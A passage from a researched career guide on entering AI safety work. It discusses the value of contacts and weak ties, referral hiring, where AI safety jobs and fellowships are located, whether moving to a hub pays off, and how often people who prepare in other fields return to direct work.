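The evidence on freelance programmers supports the compromise more directly, because modest variety beat complete focus. The evidence on business graduates supports it too, because the supposed generalists had a speciality and something else. The job postings are less clear. Many list only one main skill, but the tags leave out secondary skills, which are what this plan adds.

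It suits some careers better than others. Iterators and policy specialists can follow it easily, but a future operations director at a nonprofit with fifteen staff may need to be good at hiring, budgets and planning, with no single skill much deeper than the rest. Someone who isn't yet good enough at anything to get a job should probably concentrate on one skill before adding another.

The second subject should be one that employers want alongside the first, and job advertisements are an easy way to find out which. A software engineer could learn information security, and a researcher who evaluates models could learn how Congress works. Two hundred hours is five weeks of full-time study, so even someone who expects transformative AI soon has time for it. Judging whether the study has worked is harder, because people can use a model to write a convincing memo they don't understand. The evaluation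 researcher could write a two-page memo on a real bill, show it to a congressional aide and answer the aide's questions without help. If the aide has to explain how a committee works, the researcher needs more practice.

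## Networks, reputation and location

The researcher with the two-page memo can only test it on a congressional aide if they know one who will read it. Connections can also lead to jobs, because people hear about unadvertised work, have someone to vouch for them, and learn things that nobody has written down.

### What contacts do

Unadvertised jobs matter most to senior people. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) says that employers often say they would love to hire people with decades of experience, but may not advertise roles for them publicly. Nobody seems to have counted these jobs.

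Few AI safety jobs are open to beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. About four were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. The count covers only organisations whose hiring systems have a public feed, so it may not be typical.

A contact can help even when a job is publicly advertised, as a director's recommendation helped Lucie Philippon. In a 2025 MATS survey of its alumni, 24 of the 123 respondents credited professional connections for the fellowship's effect on their careers, and 21 credited a reference from their mentor, while 32 credited research or technical skill and 30 credited a stronger résumé. The respondents chose to take part and were judging their own careers, but their answers suggest that contacts are only part of what a fellowship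 provides.

The third benefit is access to unpublished knowledge. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* was written by a fieldbuilder who started a fellowship in January 2026 expecting to find plenty of articles about which people the field needs. Most of the important insights turned out to be unwritten or in private documents, and fieldbuilders shared them when they met by chance at conferences. This advantage shrinks when people publish what they know, as happened with the analysis of job postings.

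Unlike contacts, a reputation reaches people who have never met the person. It spreads mainly through published work, as Jeffrey Ding's did through his newsletter, and someone can build it from any city. Like the published work itself, it helps someone get considered more than it helps them get hired.

Good work does less to build a reputation in some places. The leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed thought that attending events and getting to know people was especially important in Washington. One likely reason is that an aide's best work often appears under a senator's name, so outsiders can't judge the aide by it.

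### Acquaintances and close friends

The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in 1973 that people learn more about jobs from acquaintances, or "weak ties", than from close friends, who tend to know the same things they do. Large studies later found that people more often worked at the same company as a close friend than as an acquaintance. This seemed to contradict Granovetter, but friends often have similar skills and interests, so they might have ended up at the same company anyway.

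LinkedIn's experiments offered a way to separate these explanations. Between 2015 and 2019, the company randomly varied the algorithm that suggests new connections to more than 20 million members. Some saw more suggestions of people with whom they shared few contacts, and others saw fewer. Researchers from LinkedIn, Harvard, Stanford and MIT then compared what happened to them. They measured the strength of a tie by how much two people's networks overlapped:

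strength = M ÷ (D₁ + D₂ − M − 2)

M is the number of connections the two people share, and D₁ and D₂ are their total numbers of connections. Two engineers with 300 connections each and 12 in common would score 12 ÷ 586, or about 0.02.

The researchers counted a job as coming through a connection if someone joined a company where the other person had worked at least a year earlier, and the two had been connected for at least a year. Moderately weak ties led to the most job moves. Having more mutual contacts raised the chance of a move up to about ten contacts and lowered it beyond that. When the researchers measured strength by how often two people messaged each other, the weakest ties led to the most moves. Weak ties also led to more job applications than strong ones in industries that use a lot of software or are well suited to AI.

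Because the algorithm varied at random, this is good evidence that acquaintances help people find jobs. It doesn't show whether they help by passing on news, making a recommendation or just making the company seem familiar. Even the most useful kinds of connection led to a job less than 1% of the time. In a field as small as AI safety, two people who barely know each other may easily share more than ten contacts, so the figure of ten probably doesn't apply there.

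### How referred workers turn out

Burks and colleagues (2015) compared referred and non-referred workers at nine large firms in trucking, call centres and high technology. Referred applicants had similar skills on paper but were more likely to get the job. Once hired, they were about as productive on most measures and much less likely to quit. They also had fewer accidents in trucking and produced more patents in high technology. So employers don't seem to do worse by hiring people their staff recommend.

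In an experiment by Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023), a grocery chain introduced referral programmes in randomly chosen stores. Staff turnover fell by 15%, but mostly because workers who hadn't been referred also stayed longer. The best explanation was that employees liked having a say in hiring. Larger bonuses brought in more referrals but worse ones. This is a reason to be careful with payments like Coefficient Giving's $5,000, though its staff may choose more carefully than shop workers do.

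Neither study tests references from mentors who have supervised someone's research for three months, the kind that AI safety employers trust most. By contrast, a shop worker who recommends a cousin may know nothing about what the cousin is like at work.

### Whether clusters make people more productive

Some people move to a hub because they expect to do better work near others in their field. The best-known evidence for this is a 2021 paper in the *American Economic Review* by the economist Enrico Moretti, who studied American patents filed between 1971 and 2007 and found that inventors in larger clusters produced more of them. He used two further tests to argue that cluster size was the cause. One followed inventors who moved between cities. The other used changes in the number of inventors in the same field who worked for firms elsewhere, which should be unrelated to local conditions such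 as subsidies.

Coefficient Giving relied on the paper when funding housing policy, and hired the economist Michael Wiebe to extend it. Wiebe instead found ten problems, which he describes in *Moretti replication published in AER*. The test of movers didn't use the moves, and a coding error in the other test left the data unsorted by city. Neither test showed an effect once corrected. Wiebe also found that patents from larger clusters were of lower quality, judging by citations, where Moretti had reported the opposite. The journal accepted his comment in 2026.

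The correlation between cluster size and inventors' productivity remains, but it may exist because productive inventors choose large clusters. Clusters might still raise productivity, and patents are a poor measure of AI safety research. But an interpretability researcher no longer has good evidence that moving to Berkeley would make them more productive, so the case for moving depends on contacts and jobs.

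### Where the work is

An advertisement for a job at 80,000 Hours favours people who live in or would move to the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington or London, because many of the organisations it serves operate there. According to *An EA's Guide to Berkeley and the Bay*, the Bay Area became a hub largely because early organisations and funders happened to start there.

There is no good recent count of AI safety jobs by city. Someone replying to an old forum question, *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, counted 61 of the 112 AI safety and policy jobs on the 80,000 Hours board in San Francisco, 16 in London and 35 elsewhere or remote. *AI Engineering* (2026), a job board's count of AI jobs of all kinds, found that 48% of those with a known location in April were in the Bay Area, 5.6% in London and 0.8% in Washington, with about 12% remote. This count is a poor guide to policy jobs,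 which explains Washington's small share.

A few large employers account for much of the concentration. Britain's AI Security Institute in London posted 215 of the 386 government jobs in the fieldbuilder's data. Anthropic, which has its headquarters in San Francisco, posted 253 of the 645 at frontier AI companies.

Fellowships are just as concentrated. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* offered places in Berkeley, London or remotely, depending on the mentor, and Effective Altruism's *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* told applicants to expect Berkeley in most cases. GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, ran its first cohorts in both Washington and London in 2025, with 74 fellows in total, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. It ran cohorts in both cities again in 2026, according to its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* and *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are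 open* describes another London programme.

| Fellowship, summer 2026 | Place | Length | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Mostly Berkeley | 12 weeks | $15,000, housing, meals and travel |
| GovAI, Washington | Washington | 12 weeks | $21,000 and help with travel |
| GovAI, London | London | 3 months | £12,000 and help with travel |
| Pivotal | London | 9 weeks | £6,000–8,000, travel and £2,000 towards housing |

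Some AI safety work can be done remotely or outside the main hubs. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship lets people work remotely, according to Effective Altruism's *Safety Fellowship*, and another programme on the same board requires only one week in person before two months of part-time remote research. LawZero hires in Montreal, and the EU's AI Office hires in Brussels. Sydney has a fellowship, and ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* introduces Aditya Mehta, a fieldbuilder who is trying to make Singapore the third AI safety hub.

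It is hard to tell how much moving helps. Christopher Clay looked at the careers of 647 people from nine fellowships in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, the largest such dataset, but did not record who relocated. Even if he had, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because people who can get a place in Berkeley probably differ from those who can't.

### Whether to move to a hub

The 80,000 Hours adviser who wrote the three-month plan recommends visiting San Francisco, London or Washington, or moving there if possible, because newcomers learn a lot from the people around them. Living in a hub also makes it easier to change jobs. *Location Discussion Takeaways*, an older post, reports that its author and Oliver Habryka had each worked at four organisations in the same community. Habryka also thought he would probably never have relaunched the online forum LessWrong without knowing one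 of his collaborators socially. His experience may not be typical, since people rarely write about years in Berkeley when chance meetings led to nothing.

In the July 2026 post *most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas*, matthes objected to the growing pressure on effective altruists to move to the Bay Area, which several people had urged matthes to do. Someone who can do their job from anywhere, matthes argued, should ask whether they are spending too much on housing, since spare money also makes it easier to have a useful career. A commenter replied that a person can save at most what they now spend, but might increase their impact tenfold or more by moving to their field's boomtown.

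The reply compares the most anyone could save with a gain that few people who move will see. Suppose a job hunter has $36,000, which would last twelve months at home at $3,000 a month, or eight months in Berkeley at $4,500. If they have a 6% chance of finding a job each month at home, they have about a 52% chance of finding one before the money runs out. In Berkeley, they would need about a 9% chance each month to do equally well. That's quite possible for someone who already has interviews there, but less likely for someone who knows nobody and hasn't started the reading.

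Visiting a city first is much cheaper than moving there straight away. *Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven* warns that a conference weekend at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, is nothing like living in the city. It suggests asking where the people one enjoyed talking to live, since some will have flown in from Boston. A fellowship that pays for housing is a better trial, because it lasts longer and comes with a mentor.

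Another commenter on the same post thought organisations that want staff in the office should pay them more for it. People who already have an offer can negotiate over this, and they have far less reason to worry about whether the move will lead to a job.

### What concentration costs

Of the obstacles to moving, money is the easiest to fix, and visas are harder. GovAI's Washington fellowship accepts only people who already have the right to work in the US. Its London fellowship sponsors three-month visas, and MATS offers London as a fallback to people who can't get a US visa. A researcher from Lagos could therefore spend a summer in London and leave with a mentor's reference, but would need another visa to take a job there. Someone caring for a parent or with children in school may be unable to go even for the summer.

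Living close together can also make people think alike. *AI Safety's Berkeley Bubble* argues that the field's money, headquarters and social life overlap so much in the Bay Area that the field misses allies elsewhere. The post accepts the core worries about AI and admits that many individuals don't fit the description. *Intellectual Diversity in AI Safety* gives an example of how shared thinking can go wrong. The researcher Ben Garfinkel found that classic arguments for a catastrophic leap from human-level AI to superintelligence assumed that human-level AI would itself arrive suddenly. People who all learned the subject from those arguments may not have noticed this assumption.

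*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* proposes spreading the field out, partly because the British and Bay Area communities already have different priorities. New hubs would also let people start organisations without emigrating. The shortage of supervisors would limit their size, but small hubs can still find good people whom others miss. The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship expects applicants to know the field's main concepts, but one of the top fellows in its first round had never done an AI safety programme.

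### Judging insiders kindly

Personal ties can also make people less critical of one another. A manager may accept a vague research proposal from a former housemate that they would reject from a stranger, and the housemate may later review the manager's grant. *The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries* (Hoffman, 2017) lists nepotism, too much similarity among staff and harm to under-represented minorities among the possible drawbacks of referrals. Weaker scrutiny is a reasonable worry in AI safety, where funders, employers and mentors often know each other.

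Some evidence suggests that the field hires many people without connections. The 80,000 Hours adviser says many people get jobs from cold applications. Clay found that only 12.4% of fellows had done an earlier AI safety fellowship, which suggests that these programmes mostly take people from outside the usual sequence. However, Clay relied on LinkedIn profiles, where people may leave out less prestigious programmes, and someone can have many contacts in the field without having been a fellow.

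MATS has changed its selection in a way that might help. Until 2026, each mentor's team reviewed its own applicants. For the summer cohort, MATS first screened about 2,200 people centrally and used a language model to score their materials, and only about 600 reached the mentors, who chose around 120. For applicants to its experimental research track, the score was:

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

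MATS then multiplied the research part by 1 if the applicant's experience matched the mentors' work directly, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. Someone who scored 8 out of 10 on everything would get 8 with direct experience but only 6.4 with distant experience. The formula gives no credit for knowing the right people, but it favours applicants who have already worked on the right subjects, and those applicants are more likely to know the right people. Mentors still made the final choice.

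### Which contacts to make first

For someone looking for a job in AI safety, contacts in the field are much more useful than the same number made in consulting or general technology. Suppose a consultant knows 300 people, three of whom could recommend them to a safety employer. Someone on an AI safety fellowship might meet only 30 people, but 20 of them could recommend the fellow, and some will have seen the fellow's work. This is a reason to start with direct work, or with training alongside people in the field, rather than with a prestigious general job. A PhD student whose supervisor works with safety teams gets much the same benefit.

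But the LinkedIn experiments also support part of Richard Ngo's argument that outside contacts add more to a network whose members already know each other. Those contacts mainly help the field, and they help the person who has them only once somebody in the field knows about them. A former consultant who knows executives at several insurers could be very useful to a nonprofit that wants insurers to demand safety tests from AI companies. The consultant should probably spend the first few months getting to know people at such nonprofits while keeping in touch with the insurers.

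## Whether people who prepare elsewhere come back

People who prepare for AI safety work in another field have to leave that field at some point, and some never do. For example, a consultant who plans to use contacts among insurers for AI safety has to leave consulting.

Suppose an engineer joins a bank in 2027 and plans to move to an AI safety nonprofit in 2029. By then they may care less about AI risk, which is called value drift. They may care as much as ever but be used to spending $10,000 a month. They may have a mortgage, a baby and a partner whose job ties them to a city with no AI safety employers. They may like working at the bank. Or AI systems may be doing the work they trained for. In each case the engineer stays at the bank, but the remedies differ. For example, saving half of every pay cheque addresses the spending habit but doesn't help an engineer whose skills are obsolete.

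Circumstances and values also affect each other. A commenter on one of the studies below argued that behaviour usually changes before values do, because people adjust their beliefs to fit what they are already doing. An engineer who can't find a way to help may decide after a few years that the risk was never that serious.

Some changes of mind are improvements, even if they are a loss to organisations that are short of engineers. The engineer may read more and conclude that pandemics are a bigger danger than AI, or learn that they are gifted at managing banking systems and poor at research.

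People can be kept from coming back when others assume they won't. One mother in the effective altruism movement wrote that after she had a baby, people who had known her for a long time assumed she no longer cared about having an impact. Opportunities in the movement often spread by word of mouth, so she wondered how many she had missed.

### What the retention figures measure

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people leave AI safety to prepare elsewhere and then come back. The closest data are on whether people stayed involved in the effective altruism movement.

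Savoie (2018), in *Empirical data on value drift*, looked up 38 people he had met in his first year in the movement, about five years earlier. He sorted them by whether they had given roughly half or roughly a tenth of their income or effort. Only 17 were still at the same level. Most of those he talked to had been very confident that they would stay altruistic. Their reasons for changing were mixed, but many had left university, moved city, changed jobs, married or had children. The sample included only people Savoie had kept in touch with, and he suspected that he had drifted apart from others who lost interest, so the true rate of drift could be higher.

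The count of departures also includes people who only became less involved. Todd (2020) reports in *More empirical data on value drift* that about three-quarters of the people who left Savoie's more dedicated group had moved to the less dedicated one. Only about two of the group's 16 members had given up altogether.

Todd gathered six samples. The most useful was a list of the 69 people who attended a weekend retreat in 2014. Six years later, he and his colleagues judged that about ten had dropped out, including one of the 24 speakers but none of the 14 staff. From all six samples, he estimated the share of people who would reduce their involvement over five years at about 10% for those who were highly engaged and had many friends in the movement, 20% for the 2,000 or so most engaged people, 30% for enthusiasts without close ties, and 40% for people who had pledged to donate but did little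 else. He didn't consider these figures especially robust.

The definition of "still involved" in Todd's data matters more here than the sample size, because it includes anyone who kept a pledge to donate a tenth of their income. A banker who donates but never leaves the bank counts as still involved, even though for career planning that person has not come back.

Surveys reach more people but track them poorly over time. Wildeford, in *EA Survey 2018*, compared the number of people who had taken the movement's survey in earlier years with the number in 2018 who said they had joined by then, and estimated that about 60% stay for four to five years. Matching respondents by email address gave only about 16%, mainly because people change addresses or leave the box empty. The 60% estimate misses some departures because some early members who skipped the first surveys answered the later one, which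 offsets some of the people who left.

The measured dropout rate can depend heavily on the method. *Some 2021 CEA retention statistics*, a Centre for Effective Altruism analysis of 129 people who worked for effective altruist organisations, first matched records automatically and found only 70% of them active the following year. Its author then looked up the rest by hand and found that about six people, or 4.7%, had really left. At that annual rate, about 21% would leave over five years, close to Todd's estimate for people at that level. Detecting a rise in the annual loss from 5% to 10% would take a sample of 185, so a nonprofit with thirty staff can't tell from its own departures whether it has a problem.

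The largest samples come from data on donations. Giving What We Can, a charity that asks people to pledge a tenth of their income for life, found in its 2023–2024 evaluation that about 30% of pledgers were recording donations five years after pledging. Pledgers don't have to report what they give, but surveys of those who don't report found little sign that most of them were donating. About 40% recorded nothing in the first year, so much of the apparent drift over five years comes from people who had no recorded donations from the start.

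| Group | What counted as staying | Period | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 acquaintances giving about half | Still giving about half | 5 years | 56% |
| 22 acquaintances giving about a tenth | Still giving about a tenth | 5 years | 36% |
| 69 people at a 2014 retreat | Involvement equal to keeping a donation pledge | 6 years | About 86% |
| Survey respondents | Still answering the survey | 4–5 years | About 60% |
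| 129 staff of the movement's organisations | Same job, a similar one or other visible involvement | 1 year | About 95% |
| People who pledged a tenth of their income | Recording donations | 5 years | About 30% |

People who have left are hard to find for interviews. An undergraduate interviewed eighteen members about value drift for a thesis and asked them to suggest others who had withdrawn. Two of the people they suggested agreed to talk, and both were still substantially involved. People's predictions about themselves aren't much help either. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 86% thought they would probably still be involved in three years, but the survey didn't reach people who had already left, and Savoie's acquaintances had also been confident they would stay.

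None of these studies compares people who took corporate jobs with similar people who went straight into direct work. Todd's 2019 impression that the corporate group gained no obvious advantage was based on those who returned, so it can't be used to estimate the return rate.

### Good pay and the jobs people keep

Simon van Teutem, the Dutch journalist behind the phrase "Bermuda triangle of talent", thinks people who prepare elsewhere usually don't come back. According to Fortune (2025), the vice-chancellor told van Teutem's graduating class at Oxford to change the world, though everyone knew that many were going to McKinsey, Goldman Sachs and the law firm Clifford Chance. At 22, he turned down offers from McKinsey and Morgan Stanley and spent three years on a book about why people accept such jobs.

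Van Teutem says people always describe a banking job as just a way to get a foot in the door, and then they stay. He told Fortune that the firms had worked out how to appeal to the "insecure overachiever" and had built a self-reinforcing system. The share of Harvard graduates entering careers such as finance and consulting rose from one in twenty in the 1970s to one in four twenty years later.

Those shares show how many people go in, not how many get out. "Always" is also too strong, since 80,000 Hours has worked with many people who switched to something more meaningful. But a careers charity mostly meets people who want to switch, so its experience is no better as an estimate. An adviser who watches consultants move to investment firms or former clients could see many leave and very few come back.

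Economists have better evidence on one part of this, the effect of money on whether people take public-interest work. Field (2009), in *Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice*, studied an experiment at New York University's law school, which used a lottery to assign students one of two aid packages of equal monetary value. One was a loan that the school would repay if they worked in public-interest law. The other covered their tuition, but they had to pay the school back if they did not do such work. Students with the tuition package were 1.36 to 1.45 times as likely as those with the loan to take public-interest jobs.

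The sums were equal, so they can't explain the difference, which Field attributes to how people feel about debt. But when students learned the lottery result before enrolling, those offered the tuition package were twice as likely to enroll, so the two groups may have differed in more than their aid.

In *Constrained After College*, Rothstein and Rouse studied a highly selective university that replaced loans with grants in the early 2000s. They found that debt led graduates to choose jobs with substantially higher salaries and made them less likely to take low-paid public-interest work. Standard economic theory predicts a much smaller effect, because graduates who can borrow against their future earnings have little reason to choose their first job because of a modest debt.

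Small amounts of money mainly affect the job choices of people who have very little. Coffman, Conlon and colleagues (*Liquidity Affects Job Choice*, 2019) randomly varied the support that Teach For America, a teacher placement programme, offered to nearly 7,300 applicants who had asked for help with the move into teaching. An extra $600 in grants or loans made no difference to most of them, but it made the neediest more likely to join.

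People may not notice when money influences their career choices. In *The effect of education debt on PAs' specialty choice or preference*, a study of newly qualified physician assistants, those with more debt were more likely to choose specialties outside primary care, yet only 13.8% of those who had accepted a job said that debt had influenced their choice. The link between debt and specialty is a correlation, and people who expect to enter a well-paid specialty may borrow more. Still, an engineer who feels free to leave a bank job at any time should check their bank statements to see whether they could afford to.

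All four studies cover people near the start of their careers, and none tracks people returning from corporate jobs. They also give some support to preparing elsewhere. If debt keeps people out of low-paid work, a graduate who pays off $80,000 of debt during three years at a technology company may be more likely to take a job with a congressional committee afterwards than if they had never taken the technology job. They would be less likely to take it if they finished those three years with a large mortgage. Pay is less of an obstacle for engineers moving to the best-funded safety organisations, such as METR, than for people going into policy.

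### Putting the chance of return into the decision

Let m be a person's yearly output after preparing, compared with one unit a year if they start now, and let r be the chance that they move into direct work afterwards. If those who don't return contribute nothing, the output to expect from each later year is

r × m

If someone has a 60% chance of returning, preparation that doubles their output multiplies their expected output by 1.2. On the earlier spread of AI timelines, two years of preparation had to multiply output by about 1.25 to make up for the lost time, so doubling falls just short. To break even, preparation would have to multiply output by about 2.1.

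People who don't return may still do some good. If the engineer who stays at the bank donates, volunteers or recruits others, and this is worth q units a year, the expected output becomes

r × m + (1 − r) × q

With the same numbers, the plan breaks even when q is only about an eighth of a unit. This helps high earners most, provided they donate, and the pledge records suggest that many people stop donating.

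The longer someone stays away, the less likely they are to return. The table shows the multiplier a person would need for three of the five-year rates above, assuming the same share leaves every year. It uses the same spread of timelines and assumes people who don't return contribute nothing.

| Share who leave within five years | Multiplier needed after two years away | After five years away |
|---|---|---|
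| 10% (Todd, most engaged) | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 40% (Todd, pledged only) | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 64% (Savoie, less dedicated group) | 1.9 | 4.9 |

These multipliers are probably too low, because staying involved in a movement is easier than leaving a well-paid job for it. Todd also thought that people drop out more in the early years, which would hurt the two-year plan more than the five-year one. Even so, a two-year plan can be worthwhile with a fairly high dropout rate, while a five-year plan is worthwhile only if people are very committed or become enormously more able.

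Todd's estimates also suggest that the choice of job can change r. An enthusiast with close friends in the movement is at about 10%, and one without them is at 30%. Someone who takes a 60-hour-a-week job in a city where they know nobody in AI safety may move from the first group to the second. Part of the gap must come from differences between people who make such friends and people who don't, so moving away would probably not triple anyone's risk by itself.

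### People leave direct work too

The comparison so far assumes that anyone who starts in direct work stays there. For *Retention in EA*, West (2021) asked about twenty people who knew the movement well why its most engaged members leave. Eleven said that people can't find a way to contribute, nine mentioned poor cultural fit, disagreements or personal conflict, seven mentioned a major life event, and five mentioned burnout. These are observers' views, and people who left might give different reasons. But the most common reason has nothing to do with values, and the graduate who waited years for a job at an effective altruist organisation had the same problem.

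Disillusionment is another reason. In *Why I'm leaving*, MRo (2024) describes growing apart from a movement whose use of reason and science had seemed exciting, and finding it harder to see dedicated people in it. Todd warned in 2020 that the movement had not yet been through a major scandal. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed two years later. In a later Rethink Priorities survey, relayed by The Nonlinear Library, 41% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that the movement had a vacuum of leadership. All of Todd's figures predate the collapse. People who came to AI safety by other routes may hardly have noticed it.

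Burnout in direct work strengthens the case for preparing elsewhere mainly if untrained newcomers burn out more often than experienced people. Suppose ten useful years remain and 5% of people in direct work leave each year. Someone who starts now can expect to work about 8.0 of the ten years. Someone who prepares for two years, has a 60% chance of returning and then faces the same 5% can expect about 4.0. To match the first person's total output, the second must be about 2.0 times as productive per year, hardly less than the 2.1 times needed if nobody ever left direct work. But if untrained newcomers leave at 15% a year, because they have little money and a poor manager, while people with some experience leave at 5%, the newcomer can expect only about 5.4 years, and the prepared person needs to be only 1.3 times as productive. So burnout is a strong argument for preparing elsewhere if early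 experience there protects people from it, but no one has measured whether it does.

People's involvement can change in either direction. In 2018 a commenter on Savoie's post listed what had become of the 17 people on the Centre for Effective Altruism's original 2011 team, and marked four as unknown. One of those four later returned to run a programme at the Centre. Someone else, whom the commenter had counted as still dedicated, stopped really identifying with the movement within about two years.

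### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard against staying too long is a written leaving date. Nobody seems to have tested whether one works for this kind of plan, but setting one takes little effort. The date should probably fall just after a bonus or share payment, since there will always be another one coming. It also needs someone to enforce it, such as a friend at a safety organisation who has agreed to ask in June 2029 where the applications are, because a friend will be harder to ignore than a private note.

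Field's experiment is the best evidence that commitment can work, because students with the tuition package had to pay if they left public-interest law. A funder could copy it by paying for a master's degree in machine learning and asking for the money back from anyone who doesn't then work on AI safety for three years. This would also get round Becker's problem that whoever pays for general training can't keep the trainee. The repayment rule would also penalise people who leave for good reasons, such as an employee who decides that their organisation is making things worse, so the contract should let them move to any job in the field.

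To keep expenses from rising, an employee can have the bank move a fixed amount into savings on payday and keep living on a student's budget, with a little extra for comfort. Savoie recommended that people who plan to donate put the money into a donor-advised fund, an account that can pay out only to charities, so that they can't later spend it on a fancier wedding. This makes sense for donations but not for money that someone will need to live on while changing jobs.

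Having friends in the field has the most evidence behind it, though all of it is observational. When West asked why people stay, twelve of the twenty or so named friends and community, twice as many as named moral motivation. In the undergraduate's interviews, fifteen of eighteen said that losing touch with the community could make them stop. Doing something together may matter too. *Retention in EA* discusses Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Twenty years later, 11% of its volunteers were very involved in the antinuclear movement, compared with 6% of those who had signed up but not gone. The volunteers were perhaps more committed to begin with, but the result fits 80,000 Hours' view that colleagues who care about impact are the best defence against giving up on it. A banker can get some of this by spending one evening a week on a safety project, which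 would also produce work to show an employer.

Pledges look weaker by themselves, since so few people are recording donations after five years. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that attrition was faster than the organization had thought, but that people who had made a temporary trial pledge before the lifelong one stayed at much higher rates. Some trial pledgers must have found out that they didn't want the full pledge, so those who went on to make it were a keener group. For a career plan, the equivalent is a short spell of direct work, such as a summer fellowship, before the corporate job. The person finds out whether they like the work they are promising to come back to, and gains a mentor who may offer them a job.

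Savoie's most drastic suggestion is to choose career capital that is hard to use for anything else, such as a degree in development economics instead of economics. This trades some flexibility for a better chance of coming back. Preparation with a multiplier of 1.7 and an 80% chance of return is worth 1.36, while a multiplier of 2 with a 60% chance is worth 1.2. For AI safety, this works better in policy than in engineering. Someone who spends two years on machine learning gets many more tempting offers from banks than someone who spends them studying how governments could inspect AI data centres, so an engineer needs the leaving date and the friends more than a policy analyst does.
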